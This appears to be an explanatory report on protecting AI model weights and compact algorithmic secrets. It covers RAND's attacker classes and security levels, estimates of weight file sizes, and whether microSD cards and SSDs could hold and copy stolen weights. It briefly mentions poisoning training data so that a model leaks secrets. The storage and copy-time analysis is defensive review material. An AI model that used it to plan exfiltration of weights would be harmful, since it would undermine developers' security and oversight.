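# Model weights and compact secrets: matching controls on carried objects to what could be stolen

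## What can be stolen from an AI site, and what people carry

Companies that develop advanced AI models keep their most valuable information in data centers and research offices, and they restrict what people may carry in and out, such as phones, cameras, memory cards, drives, and laptops. These rules and checks are called carried-object controls. A device ban keeps personal electronics out of a room, while exit screening has guards check people and bags as they leave. How well these controls protect information depends largely on the size of what a thief would want, which varies enormously at an AI site.

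In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone may download. The blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or 1.56 trillion bytes. Suppose that an engineer at another company has found a better way to train such a model and can write it in ten lines of code. At fifty characters a line, that is 500 bytes, about a three-billionth of the size of the model file. Anyone who understands the ten lines can leave with them in memory after handing in every device at the door, which nobody could do with the model file.

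### The things worth taking

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model performs well, and their final values are the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without any monitoring or limits that the developer puts on its own service.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, focuses on the weights because they condense the computing power, data and research that went into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the finished file avoids that expense.

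Weights sit on servers in a data center room called the compute hall. Even the second-lowest of RAND's five security levels requires companies to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops. There is usually more than one copy. RAND listed five settings in which a company may have to protect weights: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs for itself. Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. A mid-training checkpoint holds extra data for resuming the run, so it takes up more space than the finished weights.

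A developer's knowledge of how to make models is a different sort of asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights report, defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may concern training (a new architecture, a better way to clean data), later tuning (such as training on human ratings of a model's answers) or running a finished model cheaply. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

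Some insights are training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code, while others are tricks that a person can explain in a few sentences. A compact secret is one small enough to photograph, write down or remember. Many insights are compact secrets, and so are cryptographic keys, which are valuable because of what they unlock.

Configurations, the settings that describe how a company builds or trains a model, belong here too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model page publishes one as a table of 21 entries, including 93 layers, 96 attention heads, and 896 specialized sub-networks, of which 16 process any one fragment of text. The whole table fits on one screen. At a company that keeps its designs private, a photograph of the equivalent table would reveal a good deal. RAND left model architecture out of its weights framework partly because an architecture can leave a site "in the mind of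 an engineer". Many more people also need to know the architecture than need to read the weights.

Insights are spread across code on developers' drives, design documents, chat logs, slides, whiteboards, screens, and the memories of researchers and executives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it is extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate insights completely, as a company can isolate weights.

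A small secret can still be important. The same researchers saw no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easily a company can defend it. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It is compact enough that workshop participants could imagine it leaking through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The stakes are high because algorithms have improved quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain per year. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei, the AI company's chief executive, said the cost of a given level of model intelligence was falling about fourfold a year, a steeper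 rate.

Stolen weights and stolen insights also pay off differently. Weights give the thief one working model at once. An insight gives the thief nothing to run, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. (A thief who lacks them can still sell it to somebody who doesn't.)

### Who goes through the door

The people who pass a site's checks are its staff, the technicians who install and repair equipment, and visitors, and each group has access to different things. A technician may spend the whole day within reach of the servers that hold the weights and know nothing about how the company trained them. Technicians also have to carry hardware, including replacement parts and failed drives, so a flat ban on carrying things would not work for them. A researcher may know the training recipe by heart and never enter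 the compute hall. Visitors ordinarily know least, though they may learn a secret from a whiteboard they pass. The same phone rule therefore protects the weights in the compute hall and the training secrets on the research floor.

To protect weights, RAND's researchers would have a site prohibit devices near the machines that store them. To protect insights, they would have it keep outside devices out of designated research areas and screen employees and visitors as they leave. Both sets of measures first appear at the fourth of five security levels, well above ordinary corporate practice. Exit searches will find more than stolen items, because employees also remove devices and storage from sensitive areas inadvertently, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

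### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

The two RAND reports share one scheme, which starts from the question of what security a company would probably need to protect a certain asset against a certain class of attacker. The company decides whether the asset deserves that much protection.

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, or OC, meaning roughly the people, time and money behind a single operation:

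- OC1, amateur attempts. One person with limited security expertise spends several days and up to $1,000, with no infrastructure and no access to the organization beforehand.
- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts. One broadly capable person spends several weeks and up to $10,000, using hacking infrastructure that he or she already owns.
- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats. Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million. Insiders also fall in this class: they have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but they already have access, as a senior member of the research team would.
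- OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. A hundred people, some of them specialists in human intelligence or physical operations, spend a year and up to $10 million with a state's resources behind them. The most capable nations can run more than a hundred such operations a year.
- OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. A thousand people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, spend years and up to $1 billion. Only a handful of operations get this treatment.

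Each attacker class has a matching security level for model weights (WSL1 to WSL5) and for algorithmic insights (ISL1 to ISL5). WSL3 and ISL3, for example, describe systems that can likely thwart OC3 attackers. RAND makes more cautious claims at the higher levels, and describes a level 5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

The levels are cumulative, and the ISLs build on the WSLs. A company that wants to protect its insights first meets a suitable WSL for its models, then adds further measures. Its WSL and ISL numbers can differ, as in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example of a company that aims for WSL4 but stays at ISL2 because it judges its weights to be the more likely target.

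Insiders matter a great deal for carried-object controls because nearly everyone who enters a site has permission to be there. RAND states that its level 2 does not cover insider threats, and that they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. Assurance against a site's own staff begins at level 3, but a foreign intelligence service can still recruit an employee or train a candidate before they apply. Such a person has an insider's access and an OC4 or OC5 budget. To counter planted operatives at ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalization, dividing secrets so that each person knows only the part their work requires.

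An auditor should treat these levels as organized expert judgment. For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. The experts rated each vector's feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. RAND then generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack it counters.

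The 2026 report followed much the same steps. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten by correspondence, and the researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. Participants rated attacks and defenses, and the researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strict. This produced a list of 44 attack vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took 38 from the weights framework, some with heavy changes, and added six. Five of the new ones concern what people know, say or leave in view: former employees, coaxing secrets out of people in conversation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks insights.

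The panel had only twenty people and leaned heavily toward security, with four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human-intelligence attacks, but only one AI researcher and one AI safety expert. It was probably better able to judge how secrets get out than which secrets are worth the most. Panelists disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded facilities. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states.

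Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that their benchmarks "do not constitute a standard" and warn against using them as a compliance checklist. RAND said much the same of the 2024 levels. A site that lacks one listed measure may still reach the level if another measure serves the same purpose, so the auditor has to know what each measure is for.

### Four questions, in order

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline, with good reason, to match particular controls to particular kinds of insight. A single training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads, and a control that stops the theft of one form does nothing to protect the others. Asking the same four questions about each form separately avoids this problem.

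1. How large is the target? For weights the answer takes a little arithmetic. For a compact secret it is usually a page or less.
2. What could carry it? Size settles most of this. A terabyte rules out paper and memory, which leaves storage devices and the network. Ten lines of code rule out nothing.
3. What else would a thief need? Someone who wants the weights needs more than a drive that is big enough: permission to read the files, for one thing, and the key if the company has encrypted them. Someone who wants the ten lines may only need to have seen them.
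4. Which control removes that need? It may have nothing to do with the door. If the stored weights are useless without a key, the company can protect them by guarding the key, whatever leaves in a bag. If one look at a recipe is enough, a search at the exit comes too late, and the company has to limit who gets to look.

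## How large a model's weights are

A file of weights contains little besides parameters, so its size depends on how many there are and how much storage each one takes:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A byte is 8 bits, so a model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 4 bits each, the same model takes 500 gigabytes (GB).

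### Models with published sizes

Kimi K3 makes a good test because its parameter count and its file size are both public. Moonshot AI stores the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. By the formula, 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits should take 1.4 TB, but the actual download is 1.56 TB. Running the formula backward gives about 4.5 bits per parameter. Part of the gap comes from the format, which adds one 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 numbers and so averages 4.25 bits. Developers also tend to keep a few sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. (Rounding plays a small role too, since "2.8 trillion" could mean anything from 2.75 to 2.85 trillion.)

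DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese company, is similar. The preview version of April 2026 has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes about 865 GB, or 4.3 bits per parameter. The average is above 4 because DeepSeek stores the specialized sub-networks, which hold most of the parameters, at 4 bits and most of the rest at 8, according to SemiAnalysis' reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The August version, which adds a module that speeds up text generation, has 1.7 trillion parameters according to SemiAnalysis and 1.65 trillion according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026).

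Developers of such models publish two parameter counts, and only the larger one belongs in the formula. K3 uses 104 billion parameters to process any one fragment of text, but which ones it uses varies by fragment, so the file has to contain all 2.8 trillion. Using the smaller count would put K3 at 52 GB, a thirtieth of its real size.

Moonshot AI called K3 the world's largest open-weight system at its launch, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). The big open releases that followed have not surpassed it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The French company Mistral released a model with 1 trillion in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Moonshot AI's successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro,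 appeared in November with 2.8 trillion, the same as K3. The count for K3.1 Pro comes from *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI, so it should be checked before anyone relies on it.

The table applies the formula to these models and to two smaller ones that DeepSeek and Alibaba released alongside their flagships.

| Model | Parameters | At 4 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
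|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 2.8 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 1.2 TB | 2.4 TB | 4.8 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 1.6 TB | 3.2 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1 TB | 2 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | 284 GB | 568 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 27 GB | 54 GB |

A server's own listing may show a smaller size than the figures here because it uses different units. Storage makers count a terabyte as a trillion bytes, but some software counts in powers of 1,024 and would show K3's 1.56 TB as about 1.42 TB.

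### How many bits a usable copy needs

A finished model has a fixed number of parameters, but its developer can choose how many bits to use for each one and may hold copies at several precisions. Moonshot AI began training K3 for 4-bit storage only at supervised fine-tuning, the stage after the main training run in which a model learns from example answers, so earlier copies probably took more space per parameter. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek published the untuned base version of its model mostly at 8 bits. That works out to roughly 1.6 TB, nearly twice the size of the finished model.

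A thief would not need the larger copies. Moonshot AI released K3 in 4-bit form for others to run, and trained it to work at that precision. Quantizing a model after training can also reduce its performance very little. NVIDIA made its own 4-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and compared it with a version that it labels 8-bit. The two scored 88.4 and 88.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50.7 and 51.4 percent on a set of hard computer tasks. However, DeepSeek's release already stored most of its parameters at 4 bits, which weakens this evidence.

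QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a public version of K3, goes lower still, with its specialized sub-networks at 2.5 bits per parameter. Its size by the formula is about 875 GB, plus a little for the parts at higher precision. Such coarse rounding usually reduces quality somewhat, but a slightly worse copy of a leading model would still be worth stealing. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a small model of 1.5 billion parameters shrank about sixteenfold from its 16-bit size with little measured loss. Nobody has shown this for a model with trillions of parameters.

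For a site review, four bits per parameter is a reasonable working figure for the largest models today. The 16-bit file is the wrong starting point because it would make K3 look 3.6 times as big as the copy Moonshot AI gives away. A cautious reviewer would also repeat the calculation at 2.5 bits to see whether any conclusion changes.

### Models whose developers publish nothing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many parameters their leading models have. A reviewer who has been given access by one of these companies can ask for the file size. Everyone else, including governments that want to know what a site is protecting, has to estimate it.

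One way to estimate a model's size is from its speed and price, since a bigger model generally needs more hardware time per word. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used this method to compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (fragments of text) for output from the original GPT-4 and $10 for output from GPT-4o, which it also served much faster. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of 2. Outsiders have to guess the company's profit margin and the numerical precision it uses. Speed is also an imperfect guide to file size, which depends on all of a model's parameters. In a model like K3, speed depends heavily on the parameters in use at a given moment, which are a small fraction of the total.

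Erdil's history of model sizes also shows why extrapolation is risky. Parameter counts rose from 117 million in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, then fell by roughly a factor of ten in the leading models of 2024. Erdil expected the next generation to grow back to GPT-4's size or slightly past it. A site that measured the size of its weights two years ago can't assume that the figure still holds, or even that any change has been an increase.

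The other approach tests a model's recall of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from the observation that some facts cannot be worked out by reasoning. A model can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, but it can give the founding year of an obscure museum only if training stored that year in its parameters or if it guesses well. Stored facts take up room in the parameters, so a model that can recall more obscure facts should have more parameters.

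Li assembled 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of 200. The easy end has questions like the capital of Portugal, and the hard end asks about the specialties of little-known computer scientists. To set the tiers, Li used six reference models of increasing size: a question belongs to a given tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. Questions that none of the six could answer went into the top tier. Li then tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to the results:

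accuracy = α × log₁₀(parameters) + β

Here α is the slope and β is a constant. In the current version of the paper, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. To estimate a closed model's size, Li measures its accuracy and reads the parameter count off the line.

The line accounts for 91 percent of the variation in the open models' accuracy. Li removed each open model in turn, refitted the line and predicted the missing model's size. Half of these predictions were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true size, and 86 percent were within a factor of 3. A few were far off, including an estimate of about 18 billion parameters for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. The estimate for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron was seven times too large.

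Because the method relates accuracy to the logarithm of size, small errors in accuracy produce large errors in the estimated size. If 16 points of accuracy correspond to a factor of 10 in size, an error of only 5 points doubles or halves the estimate. The largest closed models are also probably larger than any open model in the fit, and at that end of the range Li has only two reference points, at about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters.

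The first version of Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely online. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two major problems. Li's scoring subtracted a point for every wrong answer, and small models guess freely at hard questions, so their scores in the hard tiers should have fallen below zero. The code reset those negative scores to zero, although Li's paper stated that it did not. This made the small models look better than they were and flattened the line relating score to model size. On a flatter line, the same high score corresponds to a far larger model. Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. For one, about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also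 have a Cape Simpson.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence took the size of the drop as a sign that the method's numbers for closed models are unreliable, and they did not offer the new estimate as the true figure. They did find that the underlying link between knowledge and parameter count held in every test they ran.

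Li, replying under the username bojieli, largely agreed. Li reran the estimate with different scoring rules and sets of open models, and got sizes for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li conceded that "no single point estimate is honest" and said the method cannot currently size closed models reliably.

The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 faulty questions. It now estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion, and Li warns that the uncertainty above 1 trillion is wider than the stated ranges. The same no-penalty rule had given 7.6 trillion in Li's reply, so the new central figure looks no more reliable than the old one. The method also counts a refusal the same as not knowing, which can lower the estimates for models that often decline to answer. Its estimate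 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of the estimate for the earlier Opus 4.5. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds.

The method can probably tell a model of tens of billions of parameters from one of trillions, but not make much finer distinctions. This imprecision matters less for assessing theft than it might seem. At 4 bits per parameter, Li's full range for GPT-5.5 runs from about 750 GB to 7.6 TB. An assessment of whether the file could fit on a device should use the low end, because overestimating the file's size would make the weights seem safer than they are.

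### Checkpoints, add-ons and smaller models

The formula leaves out the extra data in a mid-training checkpoint. To resume a run, the training software needs a precise value for each parameter and a record of recent adjustments to it. Training with Adam, a widely used method, commonly stores one 32-bit value and two 32-bit running averages, or 12 bytes, per parameter. One checkpoint for a model of K3's size would then take about 34 TB, which is six times the space of its weights at 16 bits and more than twenty times the actual download.

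Other methods need less storage. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with Muon, which keeps one running average per parameter instead of two. At 32 bits each, a parameter and its average take 8 bytes, which comes to 12.8 TB in total for the April version, about fifteen times the size of the released file. Developers can also store the averages at lower precision, so the size of real checkpoints varies quite a bit.

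The extra data isn't needed to run the model or to tune it further, and people routinely tune open models from the weights alone. A reviewer can't conclude from 34 TB checkpoints on a company's storage system that nobody could carry the model out, because a thief would need only the weights.

Some valuable files are much smaller than the main model. Instead of changing all the weights, a developer can adapt a model to a task by training a small add-on, often a LoRA adapter. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. For each table it modifies, a LoRA adapter stores two narrow tables, and the software adds their product to the original. A table of 7,168 by 7,168 has about 51 million entries. To modify it, a "rank 32" adapter stores two tables of 7,168 by 32, which together have about 459,000 entries, less than 1 percent as many.

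*A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes a recent example, a rank-32 adapter that tunes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for coding and performs strongly on benchmarks. An adapter with 1 percent as many parameters as a model that size would take up about half a gigabyte at 16 bits, compared with 54 GB for the model. An adapter does nothing without the model it modifies, which limits the harm from a stolen adapter if the company has kept its own underlying model secret. But many companies adapt open models, which a thief can download.

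Distillation also produces smaller targets for theft. A developer trains a small model to match a large one, for instance on text written by the large one, and the small model can perform much better than its size would suggest. Erdil thought GPT-4o was probably distilled from a larger model. On Erdil's numbers, at 4 bits per weight, GPT-4 would take up 900 GB and GPT-4o about 100 GB.

The technique can leave additional models on a developer's servers. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* describes how DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialized models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single V4 model to learn from all of them. Each specialist has its own set of weights, so a site has to work out the size of every model it wants to protect. A conclusion about a 1.4 TB flagship does not apply to a 27-billion-parameter model,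 which at 13.5 GB would fit on an ordinary phone.

### What it takes to run a stolen copy

Someone with the weights file still needs AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), to run the model at a useful speed. The weights have to be held in the chips' fast memory, and one chip holds only a small part of a model like K3. NVIDIA's instructions for its version of DeepSeek V4 Pro split the model across eight GPUs, and the company tested it on its B200 chips. Eight B200s have roughly 1.4 TB of memory in total, enough for the weights with space left over for the text being processed. Dell lists K3 as compatible with one of its servers, which uses NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, which have more memory.

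Using fewer bits per weight reduces both the file size and the cost of the hardware needed to run the model. QuantTrio's 2.5-bit version of K3 runs on a single server with eight of NVIDIA's older H200 chips, whose combined memory of about 1.1 TB is too small for the standard 1.56 TB version.

In its guide to running Qwen3.8-Max on a rack-sized system, NVIDIA, which sells such systems, writes that a model of 2.4 trillion parameters needs computing on the scale of a data center. That is reasonable advice for a business with many customers, but a thief who wants to study the model or use it privately would need less computing because they would serve hardly anyone.

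The thief could also rent the chips instead of buying them. In late 2024 Erdil assumed a cost of $3 an hour for an H200, or $24 an hour for a server with eight. Rental prices will have changed since then, but these figures give a rough sense of scale. At that rate, an attacker in RAND's lowest class, with a total budget of $1,000, could afford about 40 hours, and a criminal syndicate with the $1 million budget RAND assumes could afford more than four years.

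## Whether portable storage can hold and copy the weights

A microSD card measures 15 × 11 × 1 mm, about the size of a fingernail, and the largest ones on sale hold 2 TB. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, so one card can hold the whole model. A site with a model of that size can't count on the weights being too bulky to carry. Copying them is harder because the largest cards write slowly, and copying K3 onto one takes between three and fourteen hours.

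Whether anyone could read the file, connect the device or get it past a guard is a separate matter.

### Capacity

The first 2 TB microSD card went on sale in late 2024 for €259 and up, according to heise online's *The first MicroSD memory card with 2 TByte is on sale*. Cards of that size are no longer unusual, and Jennings (2026), in *Enjoy exceptional value on this 2TB Team Group Pro+ microSD card*, reported a Black Friday price of $289.99 for one made by Team Group.

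Most of the alternatives are solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data on the same kind of flash memory chips as the cards. A pocket SSD has its own case and plugs in with a cable. An M.2 SSD is a bare circuit board, about as long and wide as a stick of chewing gum, that fits inside a laptop or games console. Server SSDs are the large drives used in data centers. Another alternative, CFexpress, is a thicker and much faster memory card for professional video cameras.

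The table gives a large-capacity example of each.

| Medium | Capacity | Volume | TB per cm³ | Write speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| microSD card | 2 TB | 0.165 cm³ | 12 | 30 MB/s guaranteed, 150 MB/s advertised | $290 to $570 |
| Full-size SD card | 2 TB | 1.6 cm³ | 1.2 | similar to microSD | $550 |
| CFexpress Type B card | 4 TB | 4.4 cm³ | 0.9 | 3,100 MB/s sustained, 3,500 MB/s advertised | about $4,400 |
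| Phone | 2 TB | 112 cm³ | 0.02 | at most 1,250 MB/s through its port | $2,000 (2025) |
| Pocket SSD | 8 TB | 65 cm³ | 0.12 | 460 MB/s advertised | $650 (2023) |
| Internal M.2 SSD | 8 TB | 7 cm³ | 1.2 | over 6,000 MB/s advertised | $2,960 |
| Server SSD | 245 TB | 105 cm³ | 2.3 | 3,000 MB/s advertised | no list price |

The phone is Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max, the pocket SSD is Samsung's T5 EVO and the server drive is Kioxia's LC9, all at their launch specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 8TB SD cards are set to ship 'shortly'* (June 2026) lists the higher microSD price and the SD price, both for Sandisk cards. The CFexpress figures come from Sandisk (2026), and *Карта памяти с поддержкой видео 12K по цене дороже топового игрового ПК* (Jin, 2026) gives the price of the top version in China. *SanDisk's new 8TB PS5 SSD costs more than three times as much* (Tate, 2026) gives the M.2 drive's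 capacity, and TechSpot's *Sandisk's new PS5 SSDs cost up to $2,960* (2026) gives its price. The M.2 drive's volume here excludes any heatsink.

The microSD card holds about five times as much data per cubic centimeter as the server drive, and about ten times as much as an M.2 SSD. A server drive needs room for a connector, control chips and a casing that sheds heat. But it stands out for its total capacity. One server drive, small enough for a coat pocket, could hold more than 150 copies of K3. Drives like this matter mostly because technicians have a legitimate reason to handle them.

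The price of portable storage also gives little protection. A 2 TB microSD card costs less than a third of the $1,000 that RAND's lowest class of attacker can spend.

Some closed models may be much larger than K3. The next table is for a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 TB at 4.5 bits per parameter, 10 TB at 8 bits and 20 TB at 16 bits. The counts allow about 3 percent of each device's capacity for formatting and system files.

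| Medium | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 10 trillion parameters at 4.5 bits | at 8 bits | at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| microSD card, SD card or phone, 2 TB | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| CFexpress card, 4 TB | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Pocket or M.2 SSD, 8 TB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Server SSD, 245 TB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even in the worst case for a thief, the weights would need eleven microSD cards, which together take up 1.8 cubic centimeters, slightly more than one full-size SD card. At Team Group's price, the eleven cards would cost about $3,200, which is too much for RAND's amateur attacker but within the $10,000 budget of the next class up.

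Estimates of GPT-5.5's parameter count vary widely, but across that range the weights would fit on one to four microSD cards at 4 bits per parameter.

### The 4 TB cards

Larger cards have been in development for some time. Current high-capacity cards follow the SDXC standard, which allows up to 2 TB. Its successor, SDUC, covers capacities from 2 TB to 128 TB.

In June 2026, a poster at the Computex trade show in Taiwan advertised Sandisk's 4 TB microSD card and 8 TB full-size SD card. Notebookcheck's *SanDisk's first SD cards up to 8 TB (SDUC)* reported from the show that several companies expected the cards to go on sale soon, but nobody gave a date or a price. In mid-July, Digital Camera World's *World's first 8TB SD and 4TB microSD cards are coming soon!* still described them as forthcoming.

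The SD Association, which sets the standards, however, states in *State of memory technology and trends to watch in 2026* that multi-terabyte SDUC cards "are already shipping". TechRadar's *'SDUC cards in multi-terabyte capacities are already shipping'* checked that claim against what shops sold and found no 4 TB or 8 TB cards. TechRadar suggested that the association might mean cards shipped to industrial or specialist customers. The association might also mean test units, since its *How to prepare for the future of memory technology with SDUC* offers 4 TB samples to equipment makers.

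4 TB microSD cards appear to exist but not to have reached ordinary buyers. Notebookcheck found that even brand-new readers for the fastest current cards could not handle them, and Tom's Hardware knew of no device on the market that could. The cards will be useless at a site until somebody installs a reader that supports SDUC, so a site that keeps a register of its card readers will have some warning.

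A 4 TB card would not change much for K3, which already fits on one card. It would matter for models between about 2 and 4 TB, such as K3 stored at 8 bits per parameter (2.8 TB).

### Copying time

The time needed to copy a file depends on its size and on how fast the device can keep writing:

copying time = size ÷ sustained write speed

At 104 MB/s, copying K3 takes 15,000 seconds, or about 4.2 hours. The table gives the copying times at other speeds and for the assumed 10-trillion-parameter model.

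| Write speed | 1.56 TB | 5.6 TB | 10 TB | 20 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s (guaranteed minimum, V10 card) | 43 hours | 6.5 days | 11.6 days | 23 days |
| 30 MB/s (guaranteed minimum, V30 card) | 14 hours | 2.2 days | 3.9 days | 7.7 days |
| 104 MB/s (limit of the UHS-I connection) | 4.2 hours | 15 hours | 27 hours | 2.2 days |
| 650 MB/s (advertised, microSD Express) | 40 minutes | 2.4 hours | 4.3 hours | 8.5 hours |
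| 3,500 MB/s (advertised, CFexpress) | 7.4 minutes | 27 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.6 hours |

The spread is enormous, and much of it arises because a memory card has several "speeds", three of which matter here.

One limit on copying speed is the connection between the card and the reader. Most microSD cards use a connection called UHS-I, which has a maximum speed of 104 MB/s according to the SD Association's *Bus Speed* page. UHS-II reaches 312 MB/s, and SD Express, which uses technology from SSDs, reaches 985 to 3,940 MB/s depending on the version. The association notes that a card's actual maximum differs from the connection's.

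Advertised speeds are best cases. In *Save 35% on the 512GB SanDisk Extreme microSD card*, Horne (2026) lists write speeds of up to 170 MB/s for a UHS-I-class card, well above the standard's limit, which manufacturers exceed by using proprietary methods. Sandisk advertises a write speed of 150 MB/s for its 2 TB card, but according to heise online, the card reaches its top speeds only in certain readers. Advertisements also tend to lead with the read speed, which is irrelevant to filling a card.

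The guaranteed minimum is far lower. The SD Association's *Video Speed Class* (2016) describes ratings from V6 to V90, where the number is the write speed in MB/s that a card can sustain. The ratings exist because video cameras drop frames if a card falls behind. The card that Horne describes is a V30, so its guaranteed write speed is less than a fifth of the advertised one. *Need more phone or handheld storage?* (Horne, 2026) covers a 1.5 TB card with an advertised read speed of up to 195 MB/s and a rating of only V10.

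According to the SD Association's *SD Standard for Video Recording*, the guarantee applies only when a compatible device writes data in sequence to unfragmented space on the card. Otherwise, the card may be slower than its rating.

When a reviewer is judging whether slow copying protects the weights, the cautious choice is the fastest plausible speed, just as the cautious choice for a size estimate is the low end. For a 2 TB Sandisk microSD card, that is the advertised 150 MB/s, at which copying K3 takes 2.9 hours. The 14-hour figure is based on the card's V30 guarantee, which is a minimum speed, so the copy could take much less time.

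For SSDs, by contrast, copying will often take longer than the advertised speed implies. Many write quickly to a small reserve of fast memory, then slow down, sometimes drastically, once it is full. A 1.56 TB file is much larger than the reserve on most consumer drives, so the average speed over the whole copy will often be well below the advertised one. Copying K3 to the pocket SSD, which would take 57 minutes at the advertised speed, could take several hours. The drive or network supplying the data can also be a bottleneck.

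How quickly a phone can copy the weights depends heavily on its port. The iPhone in the table could in theory copy K3 in 21 minutes. Many cheaper phones still have USB 2 ports, which are limited to 60 MB/s, so the same copy would take more than seven hours.

These times assume one device at a time, so they are not minimums. A four-hour copy can also run unattended. Slow copying helps a site mainly by leaving more time to detect it. If an unusual transfer raises an alarm within ten minutes and someone responds, a four-hour copy will probably fail, while a seven-minute copy may succeed. If staff review the logs only once a week, there is no practical difference between the two.

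### Fast cards and large cards

Buyers of SD cards currently have to choose between speed and capacity. *SanDisk's 512GB microSD Express card drops to $98.99* (Horne, 2026) describes a card that writes at up to 650 MB/s but would hold only a third of K3. Sandisk has also launched a 1 TB version, according to *SanDisk finally launched a 1 TB microSD Express Card* (GamesRadar+). *Nextorage launches 1TB V90 SD card with 300MB/s read and write speeds* (Templado, 2026) covers a line of fast full-size cards that also stops at 1 TB.

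The forthcoming SDUC cards, by contrast, have high capacity but write slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that the 4 TB microSD and 8 TB SD cards will use the UHS-I connection and carry a V10 rating, which guarantees a write speed of at least 10 MB/s. Filling the 8 TB card would take more than nine days at that speed, or about 21 hours at the UHS-I limit of 104 MB/s.

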